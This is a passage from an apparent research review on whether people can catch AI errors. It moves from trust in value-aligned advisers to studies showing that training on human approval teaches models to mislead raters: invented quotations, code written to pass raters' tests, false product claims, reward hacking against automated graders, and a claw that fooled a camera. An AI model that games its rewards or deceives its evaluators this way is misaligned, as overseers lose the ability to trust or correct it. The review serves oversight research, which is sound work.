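In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) tested a system that learned what its user cared about. In a computer game, 24 students searched 40 buildings for threats in each of three missions. Before entering a building, they could send in an armoured robot, which took about 15 seconds. If they went in without it and met a threat, they lost health. A drone estimated the danger, and a recommendation system advised them whether to use the robot.

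The right choice depends partly on how someone weighs health against time. In the researchers' computer simulation of the task, meeting a threat unprotected and sending in the robot each had a basic cost of 10. If w is the weight a person gives to health, 1 − w the weight she gives to time, and p the chance of a threat, she should use the robot when

10wp > 10(1 − w), or p > (1 − w) / w

Someone with a health weight of 0.8 should use the robot whenever the chance of a threat exceeds 25%. If the weight is 0.6, the chance must exceed 67%.

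Each student worked with three versions of the system. The first gave advice based on its own fixed weights. The second estimated the student's weights from her choices but still used its own weights to give advice. The third adopted the student's weights.

| Measure | Fixed weights | Learned but didn't adopt the student's weights | Adopted the student's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
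| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the system (1–7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload (0–100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Trust and agreement were significantly higher with the version that adopted the student's weights, but the differences in performance were not significant. Students' choices were very similar with all three versions, and Bhat and colleagues think that students could usually decide for themselves from the information on the screen. The version that adopted their weights therefore seems to have gained more agreement by recommending what students would have done anyway.

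The simulation suggested that shared values matter for trust mainly when threats are common. This follows partly from its assumptions, because the simulated people gained trust whenever the recommended action turned out better by their own values. But trust was generally low when the simulated person and the system were both extremely cautious, even though they shared values. The system recommended precautions against possible threats, while the person judged each precaution by its outcome, so it seemed like a waste of time whenever a building turned out to be empty.

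### More chances to change a mind

One experiment shows why studies can appear to disagree. *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave crowd workers ethical dilemmas about who should receive a kidney. Some workers got no recommendations, while others got them from an AI with values either similar to or different from their own. The AI with different values had more effect on decisions overall. But when workers disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to change their minds if its values were similar to theirs.

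This is the same combination as in Grgić-Hlača's experiment, where the dissimilar adviser disagreed with people more often and so had more chances to change their minds. Suppose that a person makes 100 decisions with each of two advisers:

| | Similar adviser | Dissimilar adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Times the advice differs from her first choice | 20 | 60 |
| Times she then switches | 10 (50%) | 15 (25%) |
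| Final decisions that match the advice | 90 | 55 |

The dissimilar adviser changes more decisions, but the similar one is more persuasive when it disagrees with the person it advises, and people accept far more of its advice. Which adviser looks more influential can therefore depend on which of these results a study reports.

The last row is particularly easy to misread, because even if the person never changed her mind, 80 of her decisions would match the similar adviser's advice and 40 the dissimilar one's. Higher acceptance in the robot experiment, and perhaps in the field experiment and the air traffic control simulations, can therefore mean that the system agreed with its users more often rather than that it influenced them more.

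The middle row doesn't isolate the effect of resemblance either, because an AI that shares a worker's values will probably disagree with her mainly on close calls, where she has less reason to insist on her own choice. Narayanan and colleagues think the similar AI was more persuasive because of the values its recommendations displayed, not because workers perceived it as similar. If they are right, asking people whether an adviser thinks like them may not reveal how much its resemblance affects them.

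### Advice that stays the same

Having more chances to disagree doesn't always give an adviser more influence. In *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022) studied a game with ten boxes, each of which gave points that varied around its own fixed average. Participants made 70 choices per game and tried to earn as many points as possible. They had to decide when to explore other boxes and when to stay with the best one they had found.

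The researchers analysed data from 587 people. All of them played three games alone, which showed how much each person explored. In three further games, 442 of them received advice from an algorithm and the rest continued alone. The algorithm recommended the box with the highest score,

score = μ + φσ

where μ is the estimated average payout, σ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and φ sets how strongly the algorithm favours uncertain boxes. Before anyone opens a box, its μ is 50 and its σ is 10. If someone opens a box three times and gets an average of 62 points, its μ rises to 59 and its σ falls to 5. The researchers used three values of φ:

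| Algorithm | φ | Score of the familiar box | Score of an unopened box | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 0.4 | 61 | 54 | Familiar box |
| Balanced | 1.4 | 66 | 64 | Familiar box |
| Exploratory | 3.3 | 75.5 | 83 | Unopened box |

In simulations, the exploitative and exploratory algorithms each averaged about 61 points per choice, and the balanced one averaged 62. But participants' choices matched the exploitative algorithm's advice about 57 times in 70, the balanced one's 54 times and the exploratory one's 35 times.

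Participants could choose the recommended box without being influenced by the recommendation, so Bao and colleagues also estimated how many points a recommendation added to a box's appeal for each participant. This figure was highest among people who had explored more than their algorithm recommended. If people preferred an adviser like themselves, it should have been highest when the participant and the algorithm explored about equally.

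Part of this pattern may come from the statistical model, which assumed that people chose as erratically in the later games as in the earlier ones. Participants without advice switched boxes 32 times per game at first but only 22 times later. If an advised participant also became less erratic with practice, her choices would match a steady algorithm's more often, and this would wrongly appear in the model as an effect of the advice.

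The comparison with people who had no advice avoids this problem. In the later games, people advised by the exploitative and balanced algorithms switched 15 and 17 times, significantly fewer than the 22 switches of those playing alone. The exploratory algorithm's group switched 26 times, which was not significantly different from playing alone, although the algorithm had plenty of chances to change how much they explored, since its advice differed from their final choices half the time.

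Bao and colleagues suggest that people take consistency as a sign of expertise. This is plausible, and participants did rate the exploratory algorithm as less helpful, but the experiment didn't vary consistency separately from the kind of advice. Trying an unknown box often brings a poor payout at once, while the benefit of finding a better box comes later. Participants may have lost patience with the payouts rather than the changing advice.

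The algorithm also kept repeating exploratory advice that people ignored, because an unopened box stays uncertain and its score therefore remains high. Danwitz, Dvorak and colleagues (2025) report in the journal version of *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm‐Guided Exploration* that people were reluctant to follow exploratory advice whether or not they had ignored the same recommendation before.

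### Liking an adviser and following it

Some of the disagreement arises because people may like an adviser without following its advice. A person might want to hear the case for staying at home and then go to the party anyway. Park's participants never had to act on advice, so their preference for the reasons-only adviser doesn't show that its advice would have changed their decisions.

In the robot experiment, by contrast, students followed 89% of the recommendations from the system that adopted their values, but their average intention to rely on it was 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the midpoint. They may have agreed with most of its advice without wanting to depend on it.

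Trust ratings have a similar limitation. In Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman's *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, 89 people worked with five artificial agents and gave higher trust ratings to the agents they rated as closer to their own values. A good impression of an agent could have raised both ratings, and neither shows whether someone would check the agent's work less carefully.

### Whether the task has a right answer

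One might expect people to want a like-minded adviser on questions of value and a different perspective on questions of fact. An adviser who shares a patient's priorities can help her choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one, but shared priorities don't make the adviser better at reading an X-ray.

The kidney dilemmas had no agreed right answers and Grgić-Hlača's prediction tasks did, but the pattern of influence was the same in both, so the presence of a right answer can't explain it. Having a right answer might help to explain why similarity didn't make people follow advice in the box game, where they could see how many points their choices earned. However, students in the robot experiment also learned after each building whether there had been a threat, and they still put more trust in the system that shared their values.

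The effect of similarity may also depend on whose actions are being judged. In three studies, *The impact of information from similar or different advisors on judgment* (Gino, Shang and Croson, 2009) found that people gave more weight to similar advisers when judging their own actions and to different advisers when judging other people's. This could help explain why students trusted a system that shared their attitude to risk. It fits the kidney experiment less well, because workers there were making decisions about other people and were still more likely to yield to the similar AI when they disagreed with it.

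### Which of these studies could reveal missed errors

The researchers couldn't tell whether people missed errors in the moral dilemmas or the kidney decisions, because there was no ground truth for judging a recommendation wrong. Users in the field experiment accepted advice more often, but that alone doesn't show whether they accepted more bad advice as well as more good advice.

The robot experiment comes closer to measuring missed errors, since the researchers knew which buildings contained threats. But a bad outcome doesn't prove that the advice was bad. If the chance of a threat is 40%, advice to enter unprotected is wrong for someone with a health weight of 0.8 and right for someone with a weight of 0.6, whatever is inside. The researchers would have to judge each recommendation by the information available at the time. The similar performance scores don't suggest that greater agreement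 did harm, but with 24 students the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The box game offers the clearest opportunity to test whether people detect bad advice, because the researchers knew each box's true average and could calculate what a player should have learned from the results so far. But all three algorithms gave sound advice, so rejecting a recommendation usually meant passing up useful help. If the algorithm sometimes recommended a box that had already proved poor, researchers could measure how often players rejected bad recommendations (hits) and good ones (false alarms).

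## Does training on human approval produce errors that people miss?

When developers train a model on human approval, the raters' oversights help determine which errors remain, whereas in the adviser experiments researchers decided where each adviser would fail. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early example from a 2017 experiment, in which people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one where a robot claw came closer to grasping an object. They saw the scene from a single camera, and the claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

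Nobody trying to pick something up would make this mistake, and people missed it because their view was limited. Wen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in language models by measuring how many errors raters missed before and after the models were trained on human approval. Their results are striking, but other researchers have challenged how they trained the models.

### Reading and programming before and after training

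In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between the right answer and the wrong answer that had received the most human votes, then wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem. The benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem.

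The models, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming, were small by today's standards. They first learned to imitate example answers and then went through reinforcement learning with an automatic reward that stood in for human approval. There were three such rewards, each used in a separate training run:

- The task-specific reward for reading came from a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such questions.
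- The general reward for reading came from a reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.
- The programming reward went to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The programming reward imitates how people check code. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Raters' verdicts later correlated at 0.59 with the reward, 0.63 with each other, and only 0.49 with true correctness.

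Thirty-five experienced readers judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each and could refer to the passage. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. Raters didn't know which version of a model had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice.

| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
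|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements by raters | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Miss rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at either task, but raters approved more of their work. The miss rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading run, 23.5 in the second and 18.3 in programming. These rates come only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, roughly 100 in each comparison, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

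Raters could have missed more errors simply because they became more lenient, and the table gives a way to check this. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, M the miss rate and F the false alarm rate. Then

approval = (1 − c)M + c(1 − F)

wrong judgements = (1 − c)M + cF

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves c(1 − 2F), which doesn't depend on the miss rate. If c stays the same, any change in this difference comes from the false alarm rate, F. With about half of the reading answers correct, the false alarm rate rose by roughly 10 points under the task-specific reward and fell by 2 under the general one. In programming it hardly changed. If raters had only become more lenient, false alarms would have dropped sharply while misses rose. Raters therefore seem to have become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

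Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the raters in the two reading comparisons and for 90% of those in programming, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people. Raters didn't try less hard, either. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

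Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for outputs that were correct. In a follow-up with 160 of the questions, accuracy improved and the miss rate rose much less. This suggests that the approval-like rewards caused most of the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The reading comparison is less clear than it looks, because training on correct answers didn't improve the model's arguments. Raters often said they were unsure, which counted as a rejection, so they may have approved fewer wrong answers because the arguments were poor, without finding the errors.

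### The errors that raters approved

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. When asked what redirecting funds towards open-access journals could do, the trained model wrongly answered that it would increase publishers' funds. It supported this with a made-up quotation about open access adding $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy. A rater agreed with the answer, citing the statistics. Even if it had been genuine, the quotation would not have supported the answer, because it was about the national economy rather than publishers' income.

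The trained model also used real quotations selectively. In a story about beings called Belphins, the original and trained models both wrongly answered that the Belphins were an alien race rather than robots, and both quoted the story in support. Raters saw that the original model's quotation didn't rule out robots, but thought the trained model's quotations proved its answer.

The original model's arguments sometimes supported one answer and then the other, which made its errors easy to spot. The trained model's arguments supported one answer throughout. They still contained mistakes about cause and effect, but these were subtler than the original model's.

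In programming, the trained model's faulty programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed the rater's tests and the original's did not, even though the trained model's passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original's passed 58.3%. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled conditions, and raters who couldn't follow the logic had to depend on their tests.

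Raters also looked for familiar faults, such as code that reads past the end of a list. One problem was about giving change to a queue of cinema customers. The original model's program looked up earlier customers without checking that there were any, and raters noticed this at once. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it avoided this fault and passed all five of the rater's tests.

These examples don't fit the idea that errors are hard to see because they resemble human ones. Reading past the end of a list is a common programming mistake, and raters caught it because they knew to look for it. Training made such mistakes rarer and left faults that a few simple tests wouldn't reveal. A person might or might not make the same mistakes, since the reward depended only on passing the tests.

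The reading results are more mixed. Each wrong answer was the one that had tempted the most people, so the errors were human-like both before and after training. Only the arguments changed. They became more coherent and cited more evidence, as a careful person's would, but they also included an invented quotation, which a careful person wouldn't use when the reader has the passage open. A reader with three minutes may not have time to look for the quotation. Wen and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their findings and didn't count how often each kind of error occurred, so the relative importance of each kind is unknown.

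Automated detection with probes, which are small programs that look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity, didn't solve the problem either. One kind of probe almost perfectly identified faulty code (AUC 0.993) from a model that researchers had trained to write it in response to a trigger. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the models trained on human approval.

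### What the models could see during training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these experiments while trying to build on them. They concluded that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, because during training it received only the first 482 or so tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared these excerpts with the full stories and classified 88.6% of the excerpts in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set as lacking the information needed to answer the question. A model that answered the remaining questions perfectly and guessed at the others would be right only about 56% of the time.

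The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, their models settled on one letter, either A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. The original starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

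The critics slightly overstate their case when they say that the original paper never mentioned these restrictions. A table in its appendix lists the inputs to the reward model and the model in training, and the story isn't among them. But the paper doesn't discuss the omission or say that the code shortened the stories.

For the general reward, Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, that could process longer texts. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer and the reward model could identify which quotations matched the story. With these changes, the reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy went from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment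 it fell from about 52% to 50%.

The new prompts alone might have made a large difference, because a reward model that can recognise a false quotation can penalise it. To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement required access to the full story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompts must have removed at least part of the reward hacking. This contradicts their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information.

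Their definition of reward hacking also misses some cases that matter for raters. They looked for reward that rose while accuracy fell. If a model became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed the same, people would approve more of its errors, but it would not meet this definition.

The programming experiment had milder restrictions. It cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. The critics didn't retrain a model on this task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

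The original researchers replied that they had made the supervision flawed on purpose, to see what a model learns from a judge who can't check its work. They neither told the models to deceive anyone nor rewarded deception as such. They argued that hiding the story from the reward model simulates a person who has no time to check a long article, and added that popular training software often shortens inputs and many companies can't afford to train on long texts. In their view, the deception was still unintended because they had built the flaws into the reward model, and the people misled were separate raters.

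The raters' results give this reply some support. Before the reinforcement learning, raters misjudged 41–43% of the reading answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Hurried raters evidently benefit little from having the story. But they can still look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward model could not do, so the experiment represents an extreme form of poor supervision.

The critique doesn't overturn the finding that raters missed more errors after the models had trained against a judge that couldn't check their answers, and it applies less to the programming result than to the reading one. But the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally give both the model and the reward model the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already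 happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

The researchers didn't repeat the human study with the retrained model, so nobody knows how convincing its remaining errors were. The retrained model got 28% of its answers wrong. If raters missed 70% of those errors, the same rate as after the original training with the general reward, they would approve about 20 wrong answers for every 100 the model gave. That compares with about 35 for the original trained model and about 22 for the model it started from. Training could therefore make each error harder to catch and still slightly reduce the number that people miss.

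### Training for correct or checkable solutions

Errors can become harder to catch even when training doesn't reward persuasion. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The solutions grew longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, could reliably tell right from wrong in the starting model's work. They became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, especially on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve.

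The short time limit probably made the decline steeper, because the solutions had grown longer. Still, the result shows that people may struggle to check a model trained on verifiable rewards instead of human approval.

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to make the solutions easier to check. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was right. The larger model, the prover, alternated between two roles. It earned rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The verifier then trained on these new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

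Over several rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's, although the prover now solved far more problems. The prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call the "legibility tax".

The contractors' accuracy on the sneaky solutions, however, fell from round to round. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound apart from a single flaw, such as turning a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. This suggests that errors selected to fool a small model can also fool people. The result came from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. They also deliberately rewarded deception, so the result shows what training to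 convince a checker can do more than what ordinary training does.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. It leaves a study with human evaluators for future work.

### Errors that careful reading can't reveal

People can also approve false statements because they lack the facts to check them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant for customers who could see prices but not features. A customer who wanted a television with 8K resolution, for instance, had to ask the assistant which ones had it. During training, a larger language model played the customers. This model gave feedback on one version of the assistant straight after the conversation, and on the other only after being shown how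 the purchase would turn out.

Two hundred people then shopped with one of the two assistants. They rated it once after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether their purchase met their needs:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
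| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People first rated the assistants almost the same, so they hadn't noticed that one was misleading them. They missed the false claims because they couldn't see the specifications, whether or not the claims sounded human. The human study didn't include an untrained assistant, so it can't show how much harm training on immediate feedback did.

A related paper does compare the assistants before and after training, though it measures what they claimed rather than what people detected. According to Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, training on immediate satisfaction raised the share of cases in which the assistant said that a product had the desired feature:

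| Information available to the assistant | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product's listing doesn't say | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also used the probabilities the model assigned to different answers to estimate its confidence that each claim was true. These estimates matched the facts much better than the model's claims did, so the training seems to have changed what the model told customers more than it changed the model's underlying estimates of what was true.

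### Persuasive models and automated graders

Studies of persuasion give indirect evidence, because they measure whether people change their opinions, not whether they notice false statements. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Training methods that made models more persuasive also made their statements less accurate. The more persuasive models tended to put more information in their replies, which gives readers more to check.

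However, preference training doesn't always make a model more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of arguments, in which one had changed people's minds more than the other, added only 0.03. With about 167 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the researchers tested only one small model.

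Automated graders allow much longer training than human raters could support. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned rewards when an AI evaluator answered "yes" to questions such as whether the model's solution was correct. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions. Its reasoning had also become formulaic and detached from the problem. A person would probably have noticed this, so the errors fit that evaluator's weaknesses rather than people's. Including known correct answers for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

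*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a similar process with a relatively weak AI grader that marked answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of the model's newly gained credit that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. This share could have risen even if the grader became no easier to fool, because the model may have run out of easy genuine improvements.

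The evidence on people who check today's reasoning models is thinner. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that a weak AI judge accepted more wrong answers when it saw the reasoning behind them, while strong judges were much less susceptible. It didn't test human raters. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini to questions about digital circuits. On seven of the questions, 68% of their judgements accepted a wrong answer as correct. The students had to say which model had answered correctly, which may have suggested that at least one had. The study also didn't compare the models with earlier versions, so it can't show whether training made the errors harder to see. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) still described Wen and colleagues' result as the closest precedent for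 its own question.

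## Trials of aids that help raters find errors

Training models on rewards that imitated human approval made their errors harder for raters to catch, even though the raters worked just as hard. Researchers have tried to help raters by giving them a second model's criticisms, evidence to check against, clearer reasoning or automatic checks of each step. None of these trials separated human-like errors from non-human ones, so the case for using an aid against either kind is based on how the aid works, not on a measured difference.

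### Critiques written by a model

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early trial at OpenAI, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They asked people to list every flaw they could find in summaries of passages about 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Some people also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model, and could adopt any of them with a click. This group listed about 50% more flaws than people who worked without the criticisms.

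A longer list could simply contain more bad complaints. To check this, the researchers had some writers deliberately hide a flaw in a summary. The writers later judged which criticisms were valid and whether the reviewers had found the hidden flaw:

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

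The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed, but people made more criticisms overall, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. All of these summaries were flawed, so the figures don't show how often critiques lead people to fault a sound one. Among ordinary summaries written by the model, people criticised 54% without critiques to help them and 78% with them, but it isn't known how many of those summaries were flawed.

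These results give some hope that such aids can help raters find human-like errors, because a person had invented each hidden flaw and expected other people to miss it. Most of the model's criticisms also concerned missing content, and readers of moral reasoning noticed omissions least in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

McAleese and colleagues later trained a critic for computer code. Contractors started with the critic's comments in their review and could edit, delete or add to them. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone, but contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The critic produced even more of these by itself. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also more false ones. Part of a critic's benefit may therefore come from flagging more code, rather than from distinguishing faulty code from sound code more accurately.

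The critic also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the criticism marked the answer down substantially 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers that much. This test is valuable because it includes natural errors that a person had missed. But the 24% figure covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, so the two groups weren't equivalent, and a convincing false criticism could also have lowered some ratings.

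### Evidence, suggested answers and debate

More recent trials suggest that an aid can do harm by giving raters a conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowd workers whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker could show them search results, quotations from web pages, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The researchers showed different combinations of these to separate groups and compared the groups' accuracy on the 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest.

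When the fact-checker's verdict was right, raters who saw only search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right (86%), but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

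Evidence can give a rater a fact she lacks, and she still has to draw the conclusion herself. It should therefore help her catch false statements, whether or not people commonly believe them, but it won't help much with a fallacy that starts from true facts. The trial also couldn't reveal a misconception that everyone involved shared, because careful human raters supplied the ground truth.

In a later round with the same pool of workers, who had more practice by then, evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Practice may not explain all of this improvement, since weaker raters may have left the pool.

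Offering two answers instead of one doesn't stop people from relying too much on the model. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two answers that GPT-5 mini considered most likely, with a short explanation of each. On the questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the model's own answer was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

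The same researchers also had the model split questions into parts and pass people the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on a reading task but did not improve deception detection. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Such an aid could make strange errors harder to catch by drawing attention away from them.

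In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after). *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the usual design for such comparisons, in which the adviser argues for the right answer only half the time. If the adviser in the 2026 study did the same, the lack of a gain is unsurprising.

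Debate should be particularly useful when a rater shares the model's mistake, because one side has a reason to attack the answer the rater already believes. It works only if that side can find the flaw and the rater can follow the argument. When Jain and colleagues showed raters a written case for each verdict, accuracy didn't improve, possibly because raters ignored so much text.

A correct verdict after a debate doesn't prove that the judge found the flaw. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *FindTheFlaws* that studies of methods like debate have paid little attention to whether judges do. They assembled flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with the errors marked so that researchers can check whether judges find them.

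### Reasoning rewritten for the reader

A model can also set out its reasoning in a form that should be easier to check. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a layout in which each step states its goal, premises and result, so a reader can check that step without holding the whole solution in mind. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier ones it depends on. If the reader reports a mistake, the model keeps the steps before it and rewrites the rest.

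In the experiment, 37 people saw this layout and 43 saw ordinary step-by-step text. Each person checked solutions to four school maths problems and gave feedback on any mistakes they noticed. Two of the solutions were wrong.

| Measure | Rewritten reasoning | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions correctly judged right or wrong | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one mistake | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
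| Wrong answers their feedback corrected | 36% | 60% |
| Perceived usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Perceived ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |

The correction rates cover only people who recognised a mistake. Neither these rates nor the judgement scores differed significantly between the groups. People still rated the new layout significantly more useful and easier to use, so they preferred a format that hadn't measurably helped them, as some people did in the comparison of six reasoning formats.

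The published figures also limit the possible hit rates. In the group that saw the rewritten reasoning, 13 people recognised a mistake, so they could have caught at most 26 of the group's 74 wrong solutions, or 35%. The group's accuracy of 62% requires a hit rate of at least 24%, even if everybody approved every sound solution. The same calculation gives a range of 36% to 56% for the group that saw ordinary steps. The hit rate in this sample was therefore lower with the rewritten reasoning, but the groups were small enough for this to be chance.

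Length is one possible reason, because the rewritten solutions were about three times as long. The model also wrote separate solutions for each layout, so the mistakes may not have been equally easy to find.

In principle, self-contained steps should help readers catch any error they would recognise on looking at the right line, whether or not people commonly make it. They are less likely to help with errors the readers would have made themselves.

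### A tool that checks each step

Reasoning models can now write chains of thought with a hundred steps or more. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to look for errors in one such chain and describe the difficulties they had. Many found the text too long, repetitive and poorly organised. They lost track of which premises supported which conclusions when the model corrected itself, changed direction or skipped a step.

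The users also looked for errors in different ways. One began with the model's plan, another focused on key assumptions, and a third looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. They checked claims using web searches and their own knowledge, and some wanted a tool to flag possible errors.

The researchers then built ReasonDiag. It uses a language model to pick out the sentences that make checkable claims and link each one to its premises. It checks facts by searching the web. To check logic, it translates the premises and conclusion into formulas and uses a solver program to test whether the conclusion follows. The display marks suspect steps in red and shows which later steps depend on them.

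ReasonDiag flags a factual claim when it finds conflicting sources or none, and flags a logical step that relies on an unstated assumption. Chen and colleagues tested its detector on 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 chains of thought. It caught 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt caught 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. The researchers accepted more false alarms from ReasonDiag in order to miss fewer errors.

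This approach looks promising for human-like fallacies, because how plausible an inference seems doesn't affect the solver's result. It could also reveal omissions that readers fill in without noticing. However, the language model might add the missing assumption when it translates the argument. The user also has to pick out the real errors from a larger number of false alarms, and may dismiss a correct warning about a fallacy that seems reasonable to her. The tool could also miss an oddity such as a revealing file name, because the text can contain one without any sentence being false or illogical.

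Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The study had no comparison group and didn't report how many errors people found. Its conclusion that the tool works better than reading plain text is therefore based on users' opinions. In Schröppel's experiment, favourable opinions weren't accompanied by better error detection.

### Aids that miss the same errors as raters

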